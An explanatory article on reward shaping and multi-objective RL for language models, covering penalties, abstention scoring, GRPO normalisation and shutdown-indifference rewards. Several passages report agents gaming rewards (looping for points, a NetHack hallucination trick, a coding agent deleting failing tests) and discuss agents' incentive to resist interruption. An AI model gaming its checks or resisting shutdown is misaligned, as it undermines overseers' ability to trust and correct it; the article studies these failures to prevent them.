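Designers can adjust the penalty μ during training instead of calculating it in advance, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is under the limit. In the example, μ would climb from zero past 0.7, the agent would stop asking, μ would fall, and the agent would start asking again. Averaged over training, μ and the rate of asking can settle at the right values even though the agent keeps switching between asking and not asking. Designers commonly adjust the weight of the KL penalty in the same way, increasing it when the policy drifts beyond a set distance from the reference.

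*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on language models, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores from a program built to predict human ratings. These scores stop being useful if training pushes them too far. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two added rewards, one for sharing words and phrasing with a human reply and one for matching its intent. Increases in each reward were associated with better text up to some level and worse text beyond it. The researchers measured text quality with a set of other metrics because human ratings were too expensive.

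They then made those two levels constraints that the model had to meet while staying as close as possible to its starting policy, with multipliers adjusted automatically during training. In the version that scored highest at the end, the multipliers could turn negative, so a reward that had passed its useful level became a penalty. This version beat training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had used ten runs to find the best fixed weights. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. Setting the target levels 10% higher or lower made the results worse, so the method requires choosing good levels instead of good weights, but levels at least have a meaning outside the training run.

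Moskovitz and colleagues point out that fixing the weights at the optimal multipliers from the start is not guaranteed to work, for the reason the help-request example shows. Their own method guarantees little more in theory, because even in favourable conditions only the averages over training are guaranteed to converge, not the final policy.

### The price of a wrong answer

Some incentives can be set exactly without knowing the rest of the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model then never gains by admitting ignorance, since any guess has some chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes to charge t/(1−t) for a wrong answer and to tell the model the threshold t. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

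p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, at 0.75 it is 3 and at 0.9 it is 9.

If an answer has probability p of being right, switching to "I don't know" gives up p in expected original reward and avoids a wrong answer with probability 1 − p. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore has to exceed p/(1 − p), which is again the break-even weight. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that a credit of t for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, gives the same incentive, because guessing is then worthwhile only if p is greater than t.

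*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the rule as a training reward, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The threshold for answering is a confidence of λ/(1+λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which makes answering worthwhile when the model is at least 50% sure, and a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises the threshold to about 99%. A designer who chooses the three rewards also sets a threshold, perhaps without noticing. *TIAR* (2026) observes that the common scheme of +1, 0 and −1 fixes it at 50% for every question. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success on the question, from 1 when all attempts fail, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, but the difference in reward between the better choice and the worse one doubles when all attempts fail or all succeed.

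A correct incentive does not ensure that a model responds correctly. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Training on the rule does not reliably fix this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one experiment in which reinforcement learning left a model's decisions insensitive to the stated threshold, and another in which the model ended up always abstaining.

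*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested how well a break-even calculation predicts the behaviour that training produces. Models judged whether a program was correct. They earned a reward of b for answering "correct", which was not checked, and r for answering "buggy" if they also gave an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, a model that finds such an input with probability p earns pr on average by trying and b by bluffing that the program is correct, so honesty should survive when pr is greater than b. For one of the code models, p was 0.735, so the break-even value of r was 1.36 times b.

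Bottman and Oblomkov ran this comparison in seven settings: two code models, four sets of logic puzzles, and school mathematics problems where "I don't know" earned the certain reward. They defined honesty as collapsed when 20% of verdicts or fewer were honest. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs below 1 did, but some just below 1 did not, because a model that practises finding bugs gets better at it, which raises p and lowers the break-even during training. To test this explanation, they ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the probability fixed at the model's starting success rate, so that improving earned nothing. On the easier logic puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with real checking recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts, while all four with random rewards collapsed.

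The break-even weight therefore depends on the agent's current ability. The mathematics model got 70.1% of its attempts right before training, so the penalty that would make it indifferent between answering and abstaining is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At 80% it would be 4. This shift can also let a designer reduce the reward later. On the harder logic puzzles, models first trained with a large reward stayed at least 67% honest after it was cut to pr/b = 0.92 (with p still measured on the original model). Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

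When the added reward was too far above the break-even point, the models called many correct programs buggy. At pr/b = 2, both code models still recognised correct programs about as often as before training, but at 3 they called only 45% and 52% of them correct. Calling a correct program buggy never earned the added reward, because no input could prove the program buggy. But each update that made the answer "buggy" more likely on buggy programs also made it more likely on correct ones. In these runs, the added reward therefore had a maximum not far above the minimum given by the formula.

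### Paying an agent for being interrupted

An agent that earns reward by continuing its task has a reason to avoid interruption. The exact compensation is the value that it forgoes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that pursues one reward, R, until some moment and another, R′, afterwards. At the switch it receives a one-off corrective reward:

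value that it could still have earned under R − value that it now expects under R′

If the agent could have earned 8 more by carrying on, and expects 1 from shutting down tidily, the correction is 7, so it gets 8 either way. With a smaller correction it would gain by preventing the interruption, and with a larger one it would gain by causing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that an agent that maximises R′ plus the correction behaves optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

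Their running example is a robot at a concert. At the entrance it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Judging age by looks is right two times in three. Asking for identification gives the robot a reward of −1. A person rechecks 1% of the guests whose identification the robot has not seen, and each wrong decision found this way also gives it −1. The robot's best policy is to give everybody a wristband, because each wristband leads to a rewarded drink later and the chance of a penalty is tiny.

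No penalty, however large, makes it best for the robot to turn away guests who look too young, as it would under the entrance reward alone. Such a guest has a one in three chance of being an adult. Handing over the wristband is best until the penalty reaches 249, and above that, asking for identification is best. Turning the guest away is therefore another outcome that a fixed weight can't produce, but the corrective reward can. As the robot moves to the bar, the correction subtracts what the robot expects to earn there, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands. It then judges guests by looks alone at the entrance and still serves everyone with a wristband at the bar.

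The compensating reward has weaknesses, some of which Armstrong and O'Rourke raise. An agent that is exactly indifferent loses nothing by deleting the correction, so its reward gives it no reason to protect it. They suggest leaving a small part of the new value uncancelled, which gives the agent a slight reason to keep the correction. The calculation must also use the agent's own estimates. If the designer estimates that carrying on was worth 8 and the agent estimates 10, the agent still has a reason to resist.

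The point from which one measures the forgone value also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies systems that learn what people want by observing them, looks at a simple scheme that pays the agent what it would have expected to earn from the moment it reached the shutdown button. If that is 5 and a route that avoids the button is worth 8, the agent takes that route, even though it wouldn't mind whether anyone pressed the button once it was there. The paper suggests instead paying what the agent would have earned by avoiding shutdown, here 8. It also finds that, under the simple scheme, the agent has no incentive to build the same shutdown arrangement into other agents it creates.

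Even an added reward of exactly the right size only makes an agent indifferent to being corrected. Armstrong and O'Rourke contrast this with corrigibility, where the agent actively helps people correct it. An indifferent agent will not resist a person who uses a switch to correct it, but it has no reason to warn that person if the switch is broken.

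## When does a small added reward take over the training?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent pursuing a reward for intermediate targets instead of its intended task, which was to win a boat race. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

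DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, however, the score was the agent's only reward, so it took the place of what the designers intended rather than outweighing another reward in the training. A separate reward for finishing might not have helped, since a small reward that can be collected indefinitely can add up to more than a large one collected once.

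An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack went wrong less directly. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (D'Oro) describes training it to reach a character called the oracle. The agent received the original reward when the oracle's symbol appeared next to its own on the map. The added reward came from Motif, which has a language model compare pairs of game messages and turns its preferences into a reward for game events. With the original reward alone, the agent never found the oracle and learned nothing. It explored and survived sensibly with the added reward alone, but still never found the oracle. When trained on the sum of the two, it completed the task 30% of the time.

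The agent completed the oracle task without ever reaching the oracle's level. It ran in circles until a monster called a yellow mold appeared, then killed the mold and ate its corpse. This causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other, randomly chosen characters. The agent then stood beside a monster until it looked like the oracle, and the program counted the task as done. One reader objected that there are about 385 kinds of monster, so the agent would have to survive well over a hundred turns next to an attacker. A study author replied that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without advancing the game, so the monster never gets a turn.

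The hallucination trick already satisfied the original reward. The agent learned the skills needed for the trick from the added reward, much as the exploration bonus in the earlier coding example led an agent to discover that it could delete tests. Slightly rewording the language model's prompt changed the added reward enough that the agent went down the levels to look for the oracle instead.

### A bonus of one hundredth

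In language-model training, a small added reward can take over because GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, four correct answers that earn 1 and four wrong answers that earn 0. Two answers of each kind also earn a bonus of 0.01, perhaps for a formatting detail. The mean reward is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If all eight answers are correct and four earn the bonus, the mean is 1.005 but the standard deviation is only 0.005, so the division gives the bonus 100 times as much weight as before.

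| Group | Correct, with bonus | Correct, no bonus | Wrong, with bonus | Wrong, no bonus | Difference made by the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of eight correct | +1.01 | +0.99 | −0.99 | −1.01 | 0.02 |
| All eight correct | +1 | −1 | – | – | 2 |

The same bonus counts a hundred times as much in the second group. If one of the eight answers there were wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.33 and the bonus would shift the advantage by only 0.03. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because with all eight answers correct, even a bonus of 0.001 would give advantages of +1 and −1.

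The bonus therefore matters most on prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. At a success rate of 50%, only one in 256 groups of eight attempts is entirely correct. At 90% the share is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. So a bonus that has almost no effect early in training can drive most of the updates later, even if its weight stays the same.

### Rewards that vary more

An added reward can also dominate when the original reward still varies within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that in large groups the correlation between one of the rewards and the advantage equals

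(the reward's variance + its covariances with the other rewards) / (its standard deviation × that of the total)

If two rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by the total's. For example, if their standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then mostly follows the reward that varies more, regardless of which one the designer cares about.

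Random noise also counts as variation. In one test, an agent chose among 50 options, each with a hidden average payoff. Three rewards measured this payoff with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second was also lower whenever the first was high. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although the least noisy one was the best indicator of the right option.

Ichihara and colleagues then trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy with BLEURT, a program that scores translations, and the other used a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. Training with GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and then stopped writing Japanese. In one example,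 it rephrased the English sentence in simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

The proposed fix is to normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them up. Rewards that are unrelated to one another then have the same correlation with the advantage. This raised the judge's preference for the Llama model's Japanese translations to 68.8%. When the same model translated into Chinese, the share of its outputs that were not in Chinese changed as follows.

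| Training method | Not in Chinese | Not in Chinese, with a penalty for the wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 5.6% | 0.6% |

A heavy penalty for writing in the wrong language worked about as well as the new method, but the designer has to know about the loophole to write the penalty. Normalising each reward separately closed most of the loophole without that knowledge, as did fixing each reward's scale in advance, using its mean and variance on earlier translation data. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

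Giving two rewards equal influence can also leave both almost unchanged. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. On a Qwen model, GRPO raised the first reward from 5.55 to 5.81, while the second fell from 0.42 to 0.36. When each reward was normalised separately, they ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter, but a designer who wanted the first reward to rise would see it as a failure.

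### Keeping the rewards apart

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but for a different reason, which is that adding rewards first can erase the differences between answers. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the model writes two answers, one of which earns nothing. GRPO gives the two answers the same advantages whether the other answer earns one reward or both, because it divides the larger difference by a larger standard deviation. With separate normalisation, an answer that earns both rewards gets twice the advantage of an answer that earns one. If instead two answers are correct but too long and a third is wrong but short, all three have a total of 1, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

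After adding the normalised rewards, GDPO normalises the sum again across the whole batch of prompts, so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were right, and another, either 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. Over five runs, the model averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, and 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO.

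The differences were larger on mathematics, where another 1.5-billion-parameter model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, the model learned to keep its answers short under both methods, and its accuracy on the training problems dipped. Under GDPO the accuracy recovered and kept rising, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the model solved 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Both methods cut its share of overlong AIME answers from 91.5% to about 10% or less. Other researchers have since used GDPO for rewriting image prompts (*APE*, 2026) and for a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026).

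When rewards are normalised separately, the original size of an added reward no longer determines how much it counts. In the group with four correct answers, the 0.01 bonus would be normalised to +1 and −1, just like correctness, and would count as much as being right. To keep the bonus small, the weight has to be applied after normalisation, as Liu and colleagues do. A weight of 0.01 applied there makes a difference of 0.02 in both groups in the table, before the final step across the batch. That step could still enlarge the difference if the model answered nearly every prompt in the batch correctly every time.

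### Leaving out the standard deviation

Some versions of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The 0.01 bonus then makes a difference of 0.01 in every group, whether or not the answers are all correct. It is still the only source of updates on prompts the model always solves, but those updates are small.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that this matters a great deal for length penalties. In their scheme a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty between 0 and α, depending on how long it is compared with the other correct answers to the same prompt. Suppose all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the advantage of the shortest answer is

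(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73

The α cancels out, so on such prompts a penalty of 0.05 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a penalty of 0.4. When Arora and Zanette divided by the standard deviation, answer length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply with it. They therefore left out the division, which made the shortest answer's advantage about α/2, so the designer can control it by choosing α.

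Yet removing the division did not help the translation models, which wrote even less Chinese without it. The division scales all the differences within a group by the same factor, so removing it changes how much each group counts relative to the others, but not which reward has more influence within a group. Removing it therefore protects against a tiny bonus on solved prompts, but not against a reward that varies too much on every prompt.

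Removing the division can even make the model worse at earning a small reward that the designer wants it to learn. In the tool-calling test, GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but its rate of correct format was 0%, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the change made training unstable. Another possible reason is that the format reward had a range of 1 and the correctness reward a range of 6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives full-sized updates to groups whose answers differ only in format, and those updates are comparatively small without it.

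A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) combined this with several other changes to the training and a very simple length penalty that cuts off answers that run too long. This shortened output by over 70% and achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods. They conclude that the accuracy lost under length penalties comes from poor optimisation, and that more elaborate penalties will not solve the problem.

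### When the original reward gets worse

A reward with little influence on the updates might merely stop improving. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, worked out when it actually declines. They treat a training step as multiplying each answer's probability by e raised to the power of η times its total reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number η is the size of the step. If it is small, one step changes the average original reward on a prompt by about

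η × [Var(R) + w Cov(R, F)]

Var(R) is the variance of the original reward across the model's answers. Cov(R, F) is the covariance between the original and added rewards, which is negative when answers that score high on one tend to score low on the other. The sum in brackets is also the top line of Ichihara and colleagues' formula, so the two results describe the same effect.

The original reward R declines when w Cov(R, F) is negative and larger in magnitude than Var(R), where F is the added reward and w is its weight. Because the magnitude of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, the added reward can lower the original reward on a given prompt only if wF has a larger standard deviation than R. The covariance also depends on which answers the model currently writes, so its sign can change during training even if the weight stays the same.

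Suppose a model can answer a mathematics problem in two ways, and is given three equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A long, untidy but correct derivation earns only the accuracy reward, for a total of 1/3, while a short, neat but wrong guess earns the other two, for 2/3. With η at 1, each step multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(1/3), or about 1.4. A model that starts by guessing 10% of the time will guess more than half the time after seven steps and about 99% of the time after twenty. A short, neat and correct answer would earn more than either, but a model that rarely writes one would still shift towards guessing first, and might never recover if no such answer turned up in training.

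Lu and Jiang used these three rewards to train three Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tried established ways to combine rewards, from fixed weights to methods that compute a separate update for each reward and merge the updates into a compromise. With some models, every method improved some rewards but worsened others, even where the separate updates didn't point in opposite directions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, could improve on all three rewards under the same training. Lu and Jiang's theory gives possible reasons for the difference. For example, a model may assign too little probability to the best answer for training to reach it.

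The paper's method measures the covariance between each reward and the training signal, and raises a reward's weight whenever a running average of that covariance falls below a target. The weight on accuracy grew much faster than the weights on the other two rewards, and all three covariances stayed positive. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method had the highest accuracy of those compared, and its answers were competitive in length. On the other two models, its accuracy was sometimes slightly below that of a method that adjusts penalties to meet fixed limits, but its answers were shorter and clearer. The designer still has to choose the targets, which were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other rewards.

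In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed moving weight towards objectives that can still improve, because an easy objective can reach its ceiling early and still keep its full share of the weight. They trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model, on the same three kinds of reward and tested two remedies. The simpler one keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model reaches a new best trade-off between the objectives. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, this raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

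These GRPO results are hard to interpret because the factor should have no effect in the standard form of GRPO. If every reward in a group doubles, so does the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. The differences may therefore reflect variation between training runs. The factor can matter in methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, which Lu and colleagues also tested. Their second remedy doesn't have this problem, because it changes the weights relative to one another. It uses the gradients to estimate how much learning each objective contributes to improving the model overall, and shifts weight accordingly. With GRPO, it produced better trade-offs than all three sets of fixed weights they compared it with.

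### What changing the weight does in practice

The fixed-weight runs in that study show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. Lu and colleagues cut the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 and split the remaining weight between conciseness and clarity. Under GRPO, accuracy went from 83.2% to 83.7%, and answers became only 7% shorter.

Liu and colleagues found much the same when they varied the weight of the length reward on a 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems, so the model learns it first at almost any weight.

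Giving the length reward only to short answers that were also correct worked better than changing the reward's weight. The model could no longer collect the reward by giving up on the problem. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model scored before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight also became a more useful control, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

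Arora and Zanette also applied their penalty only to correct answers, and its effect likewise grew smoothly with α. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for 100 steps at five values of α, from 0 to 0.4. Higher values gave shorter answers and lower accuracy. For the larger model, an α of 0.1 cut the average answer on a standard set of mathematics problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. On AIME, an α of 0.2 cut it from 14,000 to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%. Answers shortened most on the problems that least needed long reasoning. Compared with training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 led to 77% fewer tokens on primary-school problems and 22% fewer on AIME.

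Accuracy dropped most at α = 0.4. Arora and Zanette think the penalty shortened the answers too quickly for the model to adapt. The incentive itself doesn't explain the drop, because α is always below 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is. They also proved that in an idealised setting, where the model can represent any policy and every problem has a correct answer within its reach, the best policy under the penalty still answers every problem correctly. In this case the added reward outweighed the original one in the updates without changing which policy was best.

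A large added reward can also work with little loss in performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that a model trained mainly on correctness mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers then added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward ranges from 0 to 1, and they added it directly to the rest of the reward. The model performed only slightly worse with it than without it. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward from a multilingual model's training improved accuracy, but the model answered every question in English.

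The translation models and DeepSeek's model both had an added reward that depended on language, but it took over only in the translation models. DeepSeek's model was rewarded for reasoning in one language, which rarely conflicts with reaching the right answer. The translation models were rewarded for readability, and the readability formula gave its highest scores to text that was not a translation at all, so a model could raise its readability reward by giving up the reward for translating.

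### Letting the training set the weight

Because the best weight for an added reward changes as the model learns, several methods adjust it automatically, some of them using the model's success rate. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a length penalty by Su and Cardie whose weight changes with the model's accuracy during training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares Arora and Zanette's penalty with one whose strength for each prompt depends on how often the model solves that prompt.

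The idea is older than reasoning models. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, studied exploration bonuses in Atari games. Such a bonus is very helpful in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, but it distracts the agent in *James Bond*, where an agent trained on points alone does much better. No single weight suits both games. Their method, EIPO, requires that the agent trained on both rewards earn as many points as the best agent trained on points alone. It enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier α, so the agent trains on

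(1 + α) × original reward + exploration bonus

α rises when the agent earns fewer points than it should, which makes the bonus count for less, and falls when the agent earns more. In both games, EIPO matched the better of training with or without the bonus, and it gave consistent gains across 61 games.

Nobody knows in advance how many points the best agent would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on points alone for comparison. To save data, it also estimates how well each policy would do from games played by the other. These estimates are reliable only while the two policies behave alike. If the comparison policy never scores, as can happen in games where points are rare, the requirement is easy to meet and does little to restrain the bonus.

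Gupta and colleagues learn the weights during training, using two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent on a weighted mixture of the original and added rewards, and the weights can differ from state to state. The outer loop measures how much original reward the agent earns and adjusts the weights to increase it. If the added reward is misleading, the outer loop can reduce its weight to zero or make it negative.

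One experiment used CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with a bonus for copying a policy known to be bad. Adding the bonus directly gave an average return of 9.04, while a method that learned weights for the bonus gave 475.5. With a bonus for copying a good policy, direct addition did slightly better, at 498.9 against 487.2. In a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the central square, the method learned to penalise entering that square.

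The outer loop calculates how a small change in the weights would alter the final policy, which assumes that the inner training has settled on one. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so Gupta and colleagues use an approximation. They showed that it works on a simulated running robot, with a penalty for using force as the added reward. When they made the penalty four times as large, standard methods stopped learning, but theirs continued to improve.

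Both methods also assume that the original reward is right. That is reasonable for a bonus meant only to help the agent learn, but not for a penalty meant to correct a flaw in the original reward. The coding agent earns more original reward by deleting tests than by honest work, so a penalty that made it honest would lower that reward. EIPO would then increase the weight on passing tests until the agent went back to deleting them, and Gupta and colleagues' method would learn to ignore the penalty.

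## Why can a large added reward fail to change an established behaviour?

The coding agent had learned to delete the failing test every time, and it kept doing so under a penalty of 0.8. A penalty of 8 or 80 would not have worked any better, because all its attempts would still have earned the same reward.

Most policies give every action a nonzero probability, so the agent will eventually try honest work. An action with probability p on each attempt first occurs after 1/p attempts on average. At a probability of 0.001 that is 1,000 attempts, or 125 groups of eight, and at one in a million it is 125,000 groups. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of seeing a rare success at least once in n attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001, the chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% only after about 3,000.

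However large a reward is, it cannot reinforce an action until the agent takes that action. For example, a button that would give an agent an enormous reward reinforces nothing until the agent presses it, which matters in the debate over whether agents would seek out distant reward buttons. But long training runs contain millions of attempts, so even a cheat that a coding model almost never tries at first can be reinforced until the model relies on it.

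Even when the agent tries the rare action, a larger reward may not produce a larger update. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight earns more than the other seven, which all earn the same. Its advantage under GRPO is √7 (about 2.65) whether it earned 0.01 more or 100 more, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows in proportion to the gap.

With the penalty at 0.8, the coding agent earns 0.2 for deleting the test, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If only one attempt in a group is honest, its advantage is +2.65 when it passes and −2.65 when it fails. Honest attempts fail 70% of the time, so GRPO on average makes honesty less likely, even though honesty has the higher average reward (0.3 against 0.2). Failed honest attempts stop counting against honesty only when the penalty reaches 1, because deletion then earns no more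 than failure. If GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the average update would already favour honesty at a penalty of 0.8.

### The pull on a rare action

Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the problem. A softmax policy keeps a score for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that score. With only an old and a new action, what matters is the difference between their scores, z, and the probability of the new action is

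p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the new action earns Δ more than the old one, the average reward is the old action's reward plus pΔ. Policy-gradient training moves z in proportion to how fast the average reward rises with z. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the pull towards the better action is

p(1 − p)Δ

The factor p is small when the agent rarely tries the new action, and 1 − p is small when little room for improvement remains. The added reward therefore has the most effect on the agent's behaviour when the agent is undecided, and almost none when it is nearly certain, even if the action it favours is the wrong one.

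Adding up these small steps gives the time the new action needs to reach a probability of one half. The results below are for Δ = 1 and a learning rate of 1.

| Starting probability of the better action | Pull, p(1 − p) | Steps to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,013 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 |

If the action is ten times rarer, the escape takes roughly ten times as long. Doubling Δ halves the time, so a larger reward does help here. But this calculation uses exact averages, which a real agent has to estimate from attempts that hardly ever include the new action.

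Many training methods also limit how much a large reward can change the model in one round. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability is a set fraction, often 20%, above its value when the model generated the sample. A token at 0.5 can therefore rise to about 0.6 in one round, but a token at 0.001 can rise only to about 0.0012. At 20% a round, going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 34 rounds, and each round needs new samples that contain the token.

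### Theorems on slow escape

With more than two actions, training can make the established action stronger even when a better one exists. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse an agent that chooses once among several actions and learns from exact gradients. Each action's score changes in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

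Suppose an established action earns 0.9 and has a probability of 98%. A better action earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, and a poor one earns 0.1 and has the remaining 1.9%. The poor action pulls the average reward down to about 0.885, so the established action is above average. Its score rises by 0.98 × 0.015, while the score of the best action rises by only 0.001 × 0.115. The established action therefore gains almost 130 times as fast as the best one.

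Mei and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among three actions, using the same rewards but two different starting points. In both, the agent initially chose the worst action 94% of the time. When it initially chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it was close to the best policy after 100 steps. With those two percentages swapped, it first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

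They also proved that training eventually reaches the best policy. After t steps, the shortfall in average reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 0.01, the bound is 10,000/t, and if c is 0.001, it is 1,000,000/t. When c is this small, the bound is of little use for predicting the result of a training run of ordinary length.

Delayed rewards can make the wait far longer. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task with at most three actions per state, in which the agent starts with every action equally likely and again learns from exact gradients. The task contains a chain of key states, and the agent cannot settle on the right action in one of them until it has learned the states on which that one depends. The time for each state is at least roughly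 the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later would take at least roughly 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps. Li and colleagues designed the task to be hard, so the result does not show how long learning typically takes.

They point out that natural policy gradient methods, on which PPO builds, avoid this growth. In the two-action case, a natural gradient cancels the factor p(1 − p), so z rises by Δ at every step. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes about 7 steps instead of 1,013. The agent still has to estimate Δ, which it can do only by trying the new action.

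In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) change how training treats bad attempts. They weight each action's contribution by its advantage times its surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability). Rare actions that turn out badly then count for almost nothing, so they no longer make the established action look good. An agent trained this way escaped much faster from the bad starting point above. Mei and Osband proved that the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the established action's probability and the best action's. But their bound also divides by the total probability of all the alternatives, so it is still large for an agent that is nearly certain to take the established action. With only two actions, the method brings no speed-up near certainty, because there is no bad third action to discount.

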